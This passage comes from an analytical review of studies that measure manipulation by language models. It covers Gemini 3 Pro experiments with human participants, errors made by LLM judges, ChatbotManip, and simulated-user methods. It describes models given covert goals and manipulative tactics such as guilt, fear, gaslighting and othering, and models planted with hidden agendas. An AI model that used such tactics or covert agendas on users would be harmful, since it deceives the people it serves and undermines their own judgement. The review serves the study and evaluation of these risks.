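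The last row shows what happens if the false-positive rate depends on the prompt. Crayton's results suggest that this can happen. In a balanced sample, the scorer's overall F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so Crayton also compared prompts on 300 matched cases. The scorer found 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims when the user expressed certainty than under a neutral prompt. A more careful rater put the difference at 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. That rater was itself a language model, and the task involved false claims about invented films rather than manipulation, but the same problem could arise when coding manipulation. A model instructed to use fear may produce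 more near-misses as well as more real appeals to fear, and a judge that counts the near-misses as appeals to fear will exaggerate the effect of the instruction.

Correcting for this requires human labels on a large random sample of responses from each condition. Crayton tried the correction with 48 labelled responses per prompt. For one comparison, it gave a difference of 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two false-positive rates of around 20% to 30% takes about 292 clean responses per condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is also unstable when $s$ is close to $f$, because the denominator is then close to zero.

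The error rates must also use the same unit as the rate they correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a judge of customer transaction agents, warns against combining recall per defect type with a defect rate per turn. For DeepMind's overall rate, the relevant recall is the proportion of cue-containing responses in which the judge marks at least one cue. The published 93.8% appears to be a figure for individual cues.

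Moving from responses to conversations changes the comparison again. Participants had at least five exchanges with the model. As a second illustration, if cues were independent across five responses, the measured rates would put at least one cue in

$$1-(1-0.303)^5 \approx 84\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.088)^5 \approx 37\%$$

of conversations. The ratio between the conditions is now only 2.3, because the higher rate is already approaching 100%. Clustering would lower both figures.

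False positives accumulate in the same way. If its errors were independent, a judge with a 5% false-positive rate per response would flag about 23% of five-response conversations that contain no manipulation. Applying the correction first, with the values in the second row of the table, lowers the share of conversations counted as manipulative from 84% to about 83% in the explicit condition and from 37% to about 20% in the other. Judge error therefore accounts for nearly half of the uncorrected 37%.

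### Other evidence on LLM judges

Researchers can test a judge without relying on human opinion by planting the manipulation themselves. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, set up two small models to pursue a covert agenda when certain topics came up and to answer normally otherwise. They covered ten kinds of agenda, including emotional manipulation, false authority and commercial promotion, with 400 prompts for each, half of which triggered the agenda. Human annotators checked a tenth of the responses to make sure the set-up had worked.

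Ten LLM judges then coded the responses under two kinds of prompt. One described the particular agenda to look for, and the other asked about manipulation in general. With the specific description, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the planted cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. With the general prompt, these figures rose to 20% and 19%. Other models' error rates changed more. OpenAI's o3 went from missing 22% of planted cases to 52%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 went from flagging 15% of clean responses to 66%. If two studies used the general prompt, one with o3 as the judge and the other with Claude Opus 4, they could report very different rates of manipulation for identical transcripts.

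DeepMind's judge uses definitions of named cues, so the results with specific descriptions are more relevant to it. Even these results may overstate the accuracy of a judge that checks for several tactics at once. When Srivastav and colleagues put all ten descriptions in one prompt, GPT-4.1 missed only 9% of planted cases but flagged 29% of clean responses. The planted agendas were also overt and confined to one reply, which should make them easier to spot than manipulation that develops over a conversation.

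The false-positive rate matters most when manipulation is rare. If 5% of responses contained a cue and GPT-4.1 made errors at its average rates under the specific descriptions, only about a third of the responses it flagged would contain one. All ten judges are models from 2025, and later ones may well do better. Srivastav and colleagues tried only one newer model, GPT-5.4. Under the general prompt, it flagged fewer clean responses than GPT-4.1 (10% against 19%) but missed more planted cases (27% against 20%).

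Rewording a judge's prompt can affect its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, using two prompts that differed only in wording. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may have been noise, since each majority was based on only 20 trials and, on some questions, the judge chose each answer about half the time. In the main experiment, Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times with the same prompt, and an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. Making the judge's output as deterministic as possible reduced this to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

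These results do not transfer directly to manipulation. Yagubyan used 29 tasks and deliberately chose pairs of answers of similar quality, whereas many responses in a manipulation study are easy to code as not manipulative. The coding of borderline responses is most likely to change with the wording of the judge prompt. A study that reports only one judge prompt does not show how many responses were borderline.

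Human coders are not a reliable standard either. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two of the researchers independently coded 100 replies from a chatbot that drew on the PUPPET tactics. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.352 and 0.486. An LLM classifier barely agreed with them, with kappas between 0.010 and 0.106. These results look very different from DeepMind's 94.8%, probably mainly because DeepMind's figure comes from examples selected for being clear.

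The DISARM researchers abandoned the classifier and instead used the chatbot's own plan, in which it named any tactic before writing each reply. This avoids the coding problem when researchers control the chatbot, but it isn't an option for outside auditors of a company's product. The plan also records the intended tactic, which may not be recognisable in the reply the user reads.

Even perfect coding would not measure how much a message affects people. Shen and colleagues applied four earlier methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to 1,035 conversations with real participants, using GPT-4o as the judge. Scores for manipulation, deception and ethical quality had almost no correlation (−0.05 to 0.04) with how far participants' beliefs moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with belief change, and the correlation was weak (0.137).

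## Experiments with human participants

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in Gemini 3 Pro's replies and also tracked what the people talking to it went on to believe and do. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries, with 10,101 participants in total: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. They have since corrected a data-filtering error in the paper, so figures quoted from early versions may differ from the current ones.

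### What the participants did

Take a British participant in the public policy experiment. The researchers pick one of three proposals for them at random, say to let local police use live facial recognition in public spaces. (The other two concern tax breaks for private schools and spending on high-speed rail.) The session then goes like this:

1. The participant rates their support for the proposal from 0 to 100.
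2. They find out more about it, either by chatting with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or by turning over six information cards. The model or the cards favour one side.
3. They rate their support again.
4. They see a petition that matches their final view and say whether they would sign it. Those who would can add a short statement of support.
5. They decide whether to give up some or all of a £3 bonus as a donation to a campaign group on the same side.
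6. They fill in a survey about the chatbot and go through a debriefing, which ends with a compulsory quiz.

Akbulut and colleagues invented the campaign groups for the study, and participants could not leave the browser window to look them up.

In the finance experiments, participants divided a hypothetical £1,000 (or $1,000, or ₹1,00,000) between a steady fund and a riskier one, and the model argued for one of them. Afterwards they could ask to speak to a professional adviser, and could stake an extra bonus on their chosen split. In the health experiments, participants picked a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two fictitious supplements, one stronger but with more drawbacks. They could then ask to consult a health adviser, or trade part of their bonus for a few days' trial of the supplement.

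Each domain therefore has four outcomes: two kinds of belief change, one commitment in principle and one that costs money. A belief counts as flipped if the participant starts on the opposite side from the model and ends on the model's side. It counts as strengthened if the participant starts neutral or on the model's side and then covers at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. These rules give odd results near the thresholds. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 60 to 78 does not count as strengthening, because a participant who starts at 60 must reach 80.

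### The two prompts and the cards

Participants in each domain were split roughly evenly among three conditions. In the explicit steering condition, the model was given a covert goal and named tactics. In the non-explicit steering condition, it was given a covert goal but told not to deceive or invent facts. In the control condition, participants read the cards and never talked to a model.

The ban on deception complicates the comparison between the prompts. Akbulut and colleagues describe it only for the non-explicit prompt. If the explicit prompt had no such ban, the prompts differed both in whether they named tactics and in whether they prohibited deception. Some of the eight cues, including false promises and false urgency, are deceptive almost by definition, so the ban should suppress them. In that case, 8.8% would underestimate how often the model uses cues when it has a hidden goal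 and no other guidance, and the effect of naming tactics would be smaller than the 21.5 percentage point gap. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test four prompts: one with named tactics, one with the ban, one with both, and one with neither.

A hidden goal without a ban is also realistic. An operator who wants a chatbot to sell supplements may write nothing about honesty.

It is also unclear how strong the explicit instruction was. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers an earlier and smaller round of this work, describes an "adversarial" prompt that gave the model manipulative mechanisms it could choose to use. If the explicit prompt in the larger study worked the same way, the model could have followed it fully without using any of them, so the 69.7% of replies without a cue do not show that the model resisted the instruction.

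The cards were also one-sided. In the policy experiments, all six supported the same side. In finance, three cards were favourable to one fund and three were critical of the other. The health cards followed the same pattern for the supplements, using invented focus-group reviews. The comparison therefore shows how much further a steered chatbot moves people than a few one-sided cards do. It can't separate the effect of steering from the effect of having a conversation, because no participant talked to Gemini 3 Pro without a covert goal. For the same reason, neither cue rate measures the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

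Google DeepMind's public summary of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), compares the rate "when we explicitly told the model to be manipulative" with the rate when the researchers did not. A reader could easily take the second rate to be the model's default behaviour, although the model had a covert goal in both conditions.

### How often the model used manipulative cues

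The cue rates of 30.3% under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering come only from the public policy conversations. In that domain, each condition had nearly 1,200 participants with at least five exchanges each, or roughly 6,000 replies. With samples this large, errors by the judge are a bigger worry than sampling error.

Appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt were the most common cues under both prompts. A model can make someone feel guilty without stating anything false, so a ban on deception does not rule out appeals to guilt. Appeals to fear are harder to reconcile with the ban because, by the study's definition, they exaggerate or invent a danger. Either the model sometimes broke the ban or the judge sometimes marked fair warnings as fearmongering, and we cannot tell from the published rates how much each contributed.

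The chatbot argued for one side throughout, but participants in the policy experiments did not find it especially one-sided. When asked whether it gave them a balanced and objective perspective, they rated it an average of 3.70 out of 5 under non-explicit steering and 3.50 under explicit steering. So a person can read several replies written to move them in a set direction, most of which contain no cues, and still think the chatbot was fairly even-handed.

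### Whether more cues meant more influence

The study reports influence as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two conditions. In the finance experiments, 327 participants flipped under explicit steering and 175 who could have flipped did not. Among those who read the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not. This gives

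$$\frac{327/175}{153/282}=\frac{1.869}{0.543}\approx 3.44$$

Under non-explicit steering, 314 participants flipped and 190 did not, for an odds ratio of 3.05. The share who flipped was 65% under explicit steering, 62% under non-explicit steering and 35% after reading the cards. The odds ratio of 3.44 for explicit steering therefore corresponds to less than twice the share who flipped after reading the cards. In finance, giving the model a covert goal and a ban on deception produced most of the effect. Explicit steering, which named manipulative tactics, had a flip rate about three percentage points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

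The table shows all twelve outcomes. The percentages are calculated from the published counts, except for the two marked "about", which are calculated from the odds ratios. The odds ratios against the cards are in brackets. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the two prompts, adjusted for multiple comparisons. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | p, explicit against non-explicit |
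|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) | 0.79 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | about 49% (2.10) | 0.40 |
| Policy: would sign petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | about 40% (1.34) | 0.55 |
| Policy: would donate | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) | 1.0 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) | 0.016 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) | 0.44 |
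| Finance: would see adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) | 0.83 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) | 0.32 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) | 0.025 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) | 0.0001 |
| Health: would see adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) | 0.99 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) | 0.72 |

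Public policy is the only domain with both cue counts and outcomes. Explicit steering more than tripled the cue rate there, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the prompts. This result is the main support for Akbulut and colleagues' conclusion that a model's propensity to use manipulative cues does not reliably predict how much it influences people.

Explicit steering had a significantly larger effect in three of the twelve comparisons: strengthened belief in finance, and both belief outcomes in health. Nobody counted the cues in either domain, so the study doesn't establish that the explicit prompt raised the cue rate there too, though this is a natural assumption, and it can't link the extra influence to extra cues.

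The health results have another possible explanation. Under non-explicit steering, participants rated the chatbot's knowledge at 2.78 out of 5 in health, against 4.32 in public policy, and they found the health chatbot very repetitive. Under explicit steering, the health rating for knowledge rose to 3.32. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have kept the model close to the information in its system prompt. The ban on invented facts could have had a similar effect. The supplements were fictitious, so a model that may not invent facts can offer little beyond a short description, and repeating that description is unlikely to persuade many people. If the explicit prompt lacked the ban, its advantage in health may come mainly from giving the model more material to use, and only in small part from guilt and fear.

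The nine non-significant comparisons also do not show that the tactics have no effect. For flipped beliefs in finance, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the prompts runs from −3 to +9 percentage points, so a moderate benefit from the tactics remains possible. The odds ratio under explicit steering is also at least as high as under non-explicit steering in every row of the table. The rows are not independent, since the same participants contribute to several of them, but a small overall advantage for the explicit prompt would fit the data better than none. At least in public policy, the data do exclude influence that rises anywhere near as steeply as the cue rate.

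### What the odds ratios leave out

The odds ratios compare the chatbot with the cards, so they depend on the effects of both. By this measure, the chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and King reports the health result in those terms. But under explicit steering, 59% of eligible participants in health strengthened their belief, compared with 49% in finance. Finance has a much larger odds ratio (4.76 against 1.04) because only 17% of people strengthened their belief after reading the finance cards, compared with 58% after reading the health cards. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually effective and suggest that reviews from a focus group may have appealed to people more than analysts' opinions or search results did.

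Two research groups could test the same model with the same prompt and cue rate but report very different efficacy because one group wrote better cards, which makes their results harder to compare.

The results also varied by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to act in favour of the model's position in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. In the policy experiment, though, the Indian participants discussed different proposals (farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers), which may account for some of the difference there. Either way, a result from British participants may not hold in India.

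### Which cues went with belief change

Comparing prompts shows the combined effect of using a set of tactics more often. To test individual tactics, Akbulut and colleagues correlated the presence of each common cue in a conversation with the participant's outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, while othering and maligning, and doubt in the environment, correlated with more. No cue correlated significantly with the behavioural outcomes.

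These results may help explain why tripling the cue rate had so little effect in public policy. Two of the three most common cues were fear and guilt, and if those put people off, they could cancel out gains from the other cues.

However, the correlations are weak evidence for that explanation. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for multiple tests. Eight cues and four outcomes would give up to 32 correlations (fewer in practice, because they left out rare cues), and at a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would make one or two of 32 look significant. They also did not assign cues at random. A model may well use guilt because a participant is resisting, so the resistance would explain both the cue and the lack of belief change. The topic could also make a cue look more persuasive than it is. If a policy invites talk of undeserving groups and people also have weak opinions on it, othering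 will seem to persuade them. An experiment in which the model is instructed to use one cue at a time, with the topic held fixed, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

King nonetheless writes that certain tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes", while adding that this needs further research. That hypothesis is reasonable for othering and doubt, but the correlations are in the opposite direction for fear and guilt, which are usually the first manipulative tactics people think of.

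### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

The PUPPET study by Shen and colleagues, introduced earlier for its taxonomy, examines the same relation in conversations where people seek advice on everyday questions. Its 1,035 participants talked to a model that had a hidden incentive to steer them somewhere harmful, a hidden prosocial incentive, or, in the control condition, no hidden incentive. For example, a person asking how to deal with debt might get a model secretly meant to sell them another loan, or one secretly meant to get them to start saving.

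Shen and colleagues report that covert steering shifted participants' beliefs further when the incentive was harmful than when it was prosocial. Most people already agree with prosocial advice to some extent, which leaves less room for their beliefs to move, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that models try harder when the goal is bad.

Shen and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between manipulation scores and belief change, which agrees with the DeepMind experiments. The two studies used different tactics, topics and judges, so they are unlikely to share a flaw by chance. But judge error could explain both results, because a noisy judge weakens any correlation and the judges in both studies make many mistakes. The comparison between DeepMind's two prompts is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses random assignment and the judge does not measure the outcomes.

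If the result holds, a low rate of manipulative cues is poor evidence that a model has little influence over its users. A developer could train a model until its cue rate under a hidden goal fell from 30% to 9% and find that it changed about as many minds on public policy as before. The training would still have reduced process harm.

### How developers have used the results

Companies have to decide which of the two measures counts when they assess a model before release. Google DeepMind bases its assessment on efficacy. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes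 contexts, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

Two months later, Google DeepMind reported on Gemini 3 Pro. The human study behind that report was much smaller than the nine experiments. It had 610 participants, all in the UK, of whom 421 were in the adversarial condition and 189 read cards. There was no condition with a hidden goal but no tactics. The report compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reached two findings:

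- Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when the prompt supplied tactics and when it only asked the model to help a simulated user decide. The report gives no rates.
- Both models influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level or come close to the alert threshold, a lower mark meant to give early warning. It explained that it relies primarily on efficacy because the critical level concerns misuse. In response to the higher cue rate, it promised only to keep monitoring the behaviour and to explore further mitigations.

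That reasoning fits the framework's purpose, because if the worry is that someone will use a model to change beliefs on a large scale, what matters is whether the model can do it. But a model could then manipulate its users far more often than its predecessor and still pass the assessment, as long as the manipulation was no more effective. The cue rate in the simulated conversations where the model was only supposed to help is arguably the report's most worrying result for ordinary users, and it did not affect the outcome.

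In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, dispute the efficacy finding itself. They point out that the average odds of belief change roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the error bars in Google's chart covered almost its entire width, so even a doubling could not reach significance. They think the most likely explanation is that the newer model is both more willing to persuade and better at it, and that the study had too few participants to confirm this.

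The sample size supports the complaint. Each participant can count towards only one of the two belief measures, depending on their initial belief. If about half of the 421 were eligible to flip, as in the later experiments, that leaves around 210 people, or 105 per model if they were split equally. With flip rates near 50%, the two models' rates would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be significantly different. A test like that would miss most improvements from one model to the next, so the report's summary of the comparison, "no significant uplift", is true but gives little information about whether the models differ.

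However, Kowal and colleagues conclude somewhat more than their data support. The error bars are wide enough to be compatible with a large rise, no change, or even a fall. A doubling is the study's best single estimate, but with so few participants it could easily be wrong.

The nine experiments answer part of the objection. They had more than sixteen times as many participants and estimated Gemini 3 Pro's efficacy much more precisely. For flipped beliefs on public policy, for instance, the odds ratio against the cards was 2.10 (95% interval 1.64 to 2.69). But Akbulut and colleagues have no comparable figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro because they tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so their data cannot show whether efficacy rose along with the cue rate. They found that more cues did not reliably bring more influence, but only for one model under two prompts, and a newer model may differ from an older one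 in many ways that affect persuasion besides its use of cues.

The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the manipulation level unchanged and still calls it exploratory. It adds a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels for risks that are significant but not severe. This tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and misalignment, but not manipulation. The framework includes a model's propensities in its assessment of misalignment, but doesn't list them among the considerations for misuse, where it places harmful manipulation.

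The framework also limits how often Google DeepMind has to repeat the human study. A later version of a model needs a new assessment only if its capabilities have increased materially and that increase could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, stayed below the alert threshold for manipulation, according to a third-party summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). As of July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was still the only model with a full safety report on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page.

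Other developers have also begun to report on manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on it, grouped with biological and cyber risks under dual-use capabilities, and covers the model's safety-relevant behaviours separately, under malicious use and loss of control. Like Google DeepMind, then, xAI treats manipulation primarily as a capability and only secondarily, if at all, as a propensity.

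## Simulated conversations with graded instructions

DeepMind's human study took more than 10,000 participants, and research ethics limited how much pressure the model could put on them. A cheaper method replaces the person with a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side of the conversation. Researchers can run the same scenario many times and change only the instruction to the tested model, from helping the user, to persuading them, to manipulating them. If everything else stays the same, a systematic rise in manipulation must come from the instruction. The method also allows a condition that the human experiments lacked, in which the model's only goal is to help the user.

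### ChatbotManip

Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, applied this idea to three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their scenarios came from four contexts:

- Consumer advice, with 85 fictional situations in which a product's chatbot might sell the user something.
- Personal advice, where an institution's interests may conflict with the user's, for example over a career decision.
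- Citizen advice, based on 20 real referendums.
- Controversial propositions, 56 in all, such as whether governments and technology companies must do more to protect online privacy.

Each scenario had several possible outcomes, one of which was the chatbot's target. For instance, a chatbot that guides families through airport security might have to sell them a paid fast pass. The chatbot was instructed to be helpful, to be persuasive, or to use one of seven tactics from a list by the philosopher Noggle: guilt-tripping, peer pressure, gaslighting, fear enhancement, emotional blackmail, reciprocity pressure (doing a small favour to create an obligation) and negging (making someone feel bad about themselves and offering compliance as the remedy).

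A single model wrote both sides of each conversation, then recorded what the user chose and scored how well the dialogue represented the tactic. This is more like writing fiction about a manipulative chatbot than acting as one. A model may write lines for a fictional chatbot that it would not use on a real user, and it can also write user lines that make the tactic easier to use. In the published example of negging, the user says "I do want to be seen as an effective leader" just when the chatbot needs an opening. Asking for a good representation of the tactic probably also made the manipulation more obvious than it would be in a live conversation.

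Seven paid annotators who had passed a screening test rated the conversations, so the errors of LLM judges do not affect the results. They used a seven-point scale to rate whether the chatbot was manipulative in general and whether it used each tactic. To check agreement, three of them rated each of 100 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for manipulation in general and lower for every tactic, ranging from 0.59 for peer pressure to 0.17 for negging.

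Contro and colleagues put more weight on Gwet's AC1, which is 0.80 for general manipulation and is less likely to drop sharply when nearly all cases fall into one category. They justify this choice by saying that 80% of the conversations came from manipulation prompts, but the counts in their table put the share at about 60%. With that mix, about two thirds of the codes would be "manipulative", which is not uneven enough to justify setting aside the alpha of 0.61, a value that is still respectable for this kind of coding.

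Annotators found manipulation in about 84% of conversations where the instructions named a tactic, 75% where they told the model to persuade, and 10% where they told it to help.

### What the models did when told only to persuade

When instructed to persuade, the models most often used gaslighting (56% of conversations), fear enhancement (27%) and guilt-tripping (26%). The three models behaved similarly, except that Llama used less fear enhancement.

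The gaslighting figure calls for some caution. The definition covers anything that makes the user doubt their own judgement and rely more on the chatbot's advice, which could include a forceful argument that the user is mistaken. Gaslighting also had the lowest AC1 of any tactic, at 0.24.

These conversations can be hard to code. In one published example, a navigation assistant told only to persuade tries to sell a premium service for $9.99 a month. When the user asks for a free alternative, the assistant replies that the free routes will leave them stuck in traffic and that the subscription can save up to $50 a month on fuel. Because the product is fictional, neither claim can be checked, and the coder has to decide whether this is ordinary salesmanship or manipulation.

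It is also possible that these models were instructed to manipulate. The paper's appendix prints only the guilt-tripping version of the prompt, which includes an instruction to "use this type of manipulation" on the human. If the persuasion version kept that line and changed only the label, the 75% partly reflects an instruction to manipulate. The same template gives the model the goal of convincing the human to choose the target option. Contro and colleagues describe the helpful conversations as having a target option too, so the 10% may not be the rate for a chatbot with no goal.

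The increase from 10% to 75% is far too large to be sampling error. The increase from 75% to 84% is much less certain. With 144 annotations for persuasion and 450 for named tactics, a rough 95% interval for the nine-point difference runs from 1 to 17 points. Accounting for conversations that several people annotated would widen it.

All these rates come from models that are now about two years old. The Civic and Responsible AI research group's publication page, *AI oversight*, lists the paper at a 2026 workshop with the same 84%, so a reader could easily mistake that figure for a new measurement.

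### DeepMind's simulated dialogues

Akbulut and colleagues supplemented their human study with simulated conversations about public policy, in which one model played the participant and the model under test replied. Two of the three conditions, explicit and non-explicit steering, corresponded to those in the human study. In the third, a neutral condition, the model had to help the participant reach a decision.

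Four personas, or character descriptions, told the simulated participant how much it knew and how much to resist:

| | Low resistance | High resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Low expertise | Lacks the information to object, so tends to accept advice | Doubts that the assistant knows any more, so challenges it |
| High expertise | Assumes that the assistant knows more still, so defers to it | Trusts its own knowledge and disagrees readily |

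All four personas also had an instruction to ask follow-up questions where something was unclear or unconvincing.

The LLM judge found manipulative cues in 64.5% of responses under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 1.9% in the neutral condition. The next table compares these rates with the other results, but its rows match only loosely because the middle one combines a plain instruction to persuade with a hidden goal.

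| Instruction | ChatbotManip (conversations) | DeepMind, simulated users (responses) | DeepMind, people (responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the user | 10% | 1.9% | Not tested |
| Persuade, or pursue a hidden goal | 75% | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Use named tactics | 84% | 64.5% | 30.3% |

The largest increase in ChatbotManip comes with the instruction to persuade, whereas in DeepMind's simulations it comes when the prompt names tactics. Much of this difference may arise because ChatbotManip counts conversations and DeepMind counts replies. Converted to five-reply conversations as before, again assuming independence, DeepMind's rates would put at least one cue in about 9%, 72% and 99% of conversations. The first two figures are close to ChatbotManip's, though partly by luck, since the studies used different models, tactics and coders. But a conversation-level rate of 75% has little room to rise,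 whatever the next instruction is.

The neutral condition provides a baseline that the human study lacked. In simulation, a hidden goal raised the measured rate of manipulative behaviour almost twelvefold, from 1.9% in the neutral condition. The exact multiple means little, because much or all of that 1.9% could be false positives.

Nobody knows what the neutral rate would be with real people. It might be lower than with simulated users, as the other two rates were. But if simulated users draw out cues mainly by resisting, the gap could disappear when the model gives them nothing to resist.

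### Why simulated users drew out more cues

The rate with simulated users was 2.1 times the human rate under explicit steering and 2.5 times under non-explicit steering. In an appendix, Akbulut and colleagues call the two sets of results "broadly similar". That description fits the order of the conditions and the most common cues (fear, guilt and othering in both), but not the rates themselves. In the main text, they attribute the higher rates to differences in how real and synthetic participants interact.

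Their appendix suggests another explanation. Because no person would read the output, they could prompt the model to act more adversarially than would have been acceptable with human participants. They do not say how the prompts differed, or in which conditions. If the prompts did differ, they could explain some of the difference between the results with people and those with simulated users.

Harsher prompts would most naturally explain the rise under explicit steering. They explain the rise under non-explicit steering less well, because the rate there rose by a larger factor even though the prompt was not supposed to ask for manipulation. They could explain it only if the researchers had also loosened the non-explicit prompt, for instance by dropping the ban on deception.

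Scripted resistance is another possible explanation for the gap, because a model whose first argument fails may then appeal to guilt or fear. Akbulut and colleagues publish no rates by persona, but their averages limit how much resistance could explain. If half the replies went to resistant personas and every one of those replies contained a cue, 29% of replies to deferential users would also have to contain cues to bring the average up to 64.5%. That is about the average for real participants (30.3%), some of whom surely resisted. So scripted resistance is unlikely to explain the whole gap under explicit steering. It could easily explain the gap under non-explicit steering, where a rate of 36% with resistant users and 9% with deferential ones would be enough.

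The last candidate is that simulated users behave differently from people even where no persona tells them to. There is good evidence for this, though from other kinds of conversation. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users of an AI agent asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, against 9.8% for people, and used polite expressions about twice as often. The agent was also more polite with simulated users, using polite expressions in 52.0% of its turns, against 41.1% with people. A simulated user can therefore change the model's replies, which are the text that a study of manipulation would code.

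It is harder to say whether simulated users raise or lower measured manipulation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative and too uniform, and showed less frustration than real users. This would suggest that simulated users resist a model less than people do, and perhaps give it fewer cues.

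*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user held, and compared the user's actual next message with one written by a simulator. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna simulated the user, it pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. On a smaller set of conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges, about twice as often as the real users, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so after 13.5%.

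Luna's pushback depended most on whether the assistant seemed to be wrong. After challenges, it rose from 21.1% when an LLM judge rated the assistant's position correct to 48.8% when the judge rated it incorrect. Real users' pushback rose much less, from 19.3% to 23.8%. This suggests that simulation could inflate a cue rate. If a model instructed to manipulate exaggerates, a well-informed simulated user may object where a real person might have let the claim pass, and the objection may prompt the model to push again. No one has tested this directly, and Huang's conversations were not about manipulation.

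Simulated users may also respond to different tactics than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans? (2026)* used an online forum where people confirm whether a reply changed their view, and found that models give less weight than people do to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. If an appeal to guilt fails on a simulated user, the tested model might repeat it or give it up, so the cue rate could rise or fall.

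People's own reactions are also more varied than two levels of resistance. The researchers behind *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* sorted 1,927 messages from people talking to a manipulative chatbot into 16 strategies for engaging with it, resisting it or trying to regulate it. (Some of these participants saw live warnings about the tactics, so they probably resisted more than ordinary users would.)

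Some simulations come close to the human result. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) built simulated clients from human participants' descriptions of themselves, then had the same persuader model talk to both groups. On one measure, a judge scored the model 7.85 with the people and 7.50 with their simulated counterparts, and the other two measures were similarly close. These are scores for persuasion rather than counts of cues, but they suggest that it helps to match simulated users to real participants, which DeepMind did not do with its four personas.

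DeepMind's published results do not distinguish between the three explanations, because the users changed and the prompts may have changed too. Rates by persona would show how much resistance matters. Running simulated users on the exact prompts from the human study would control for adversarial wording. Other researchers could run this second test, since King reports that Google DeepMind has released the materials needed to repeat the human experiments.

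### Ranking conditions and predicting rates

Simulation has ranked instructions well so far. Explicit steering produced many more cues than non-explicit steering, both with people and with simulated users. A simulator that inflates the results in every condition will usually still rank the conditions in the same order. The ranking is less reliable when two conditions have similar results, because the simulator's error can depend on what the tested model says, as it did with Luna.

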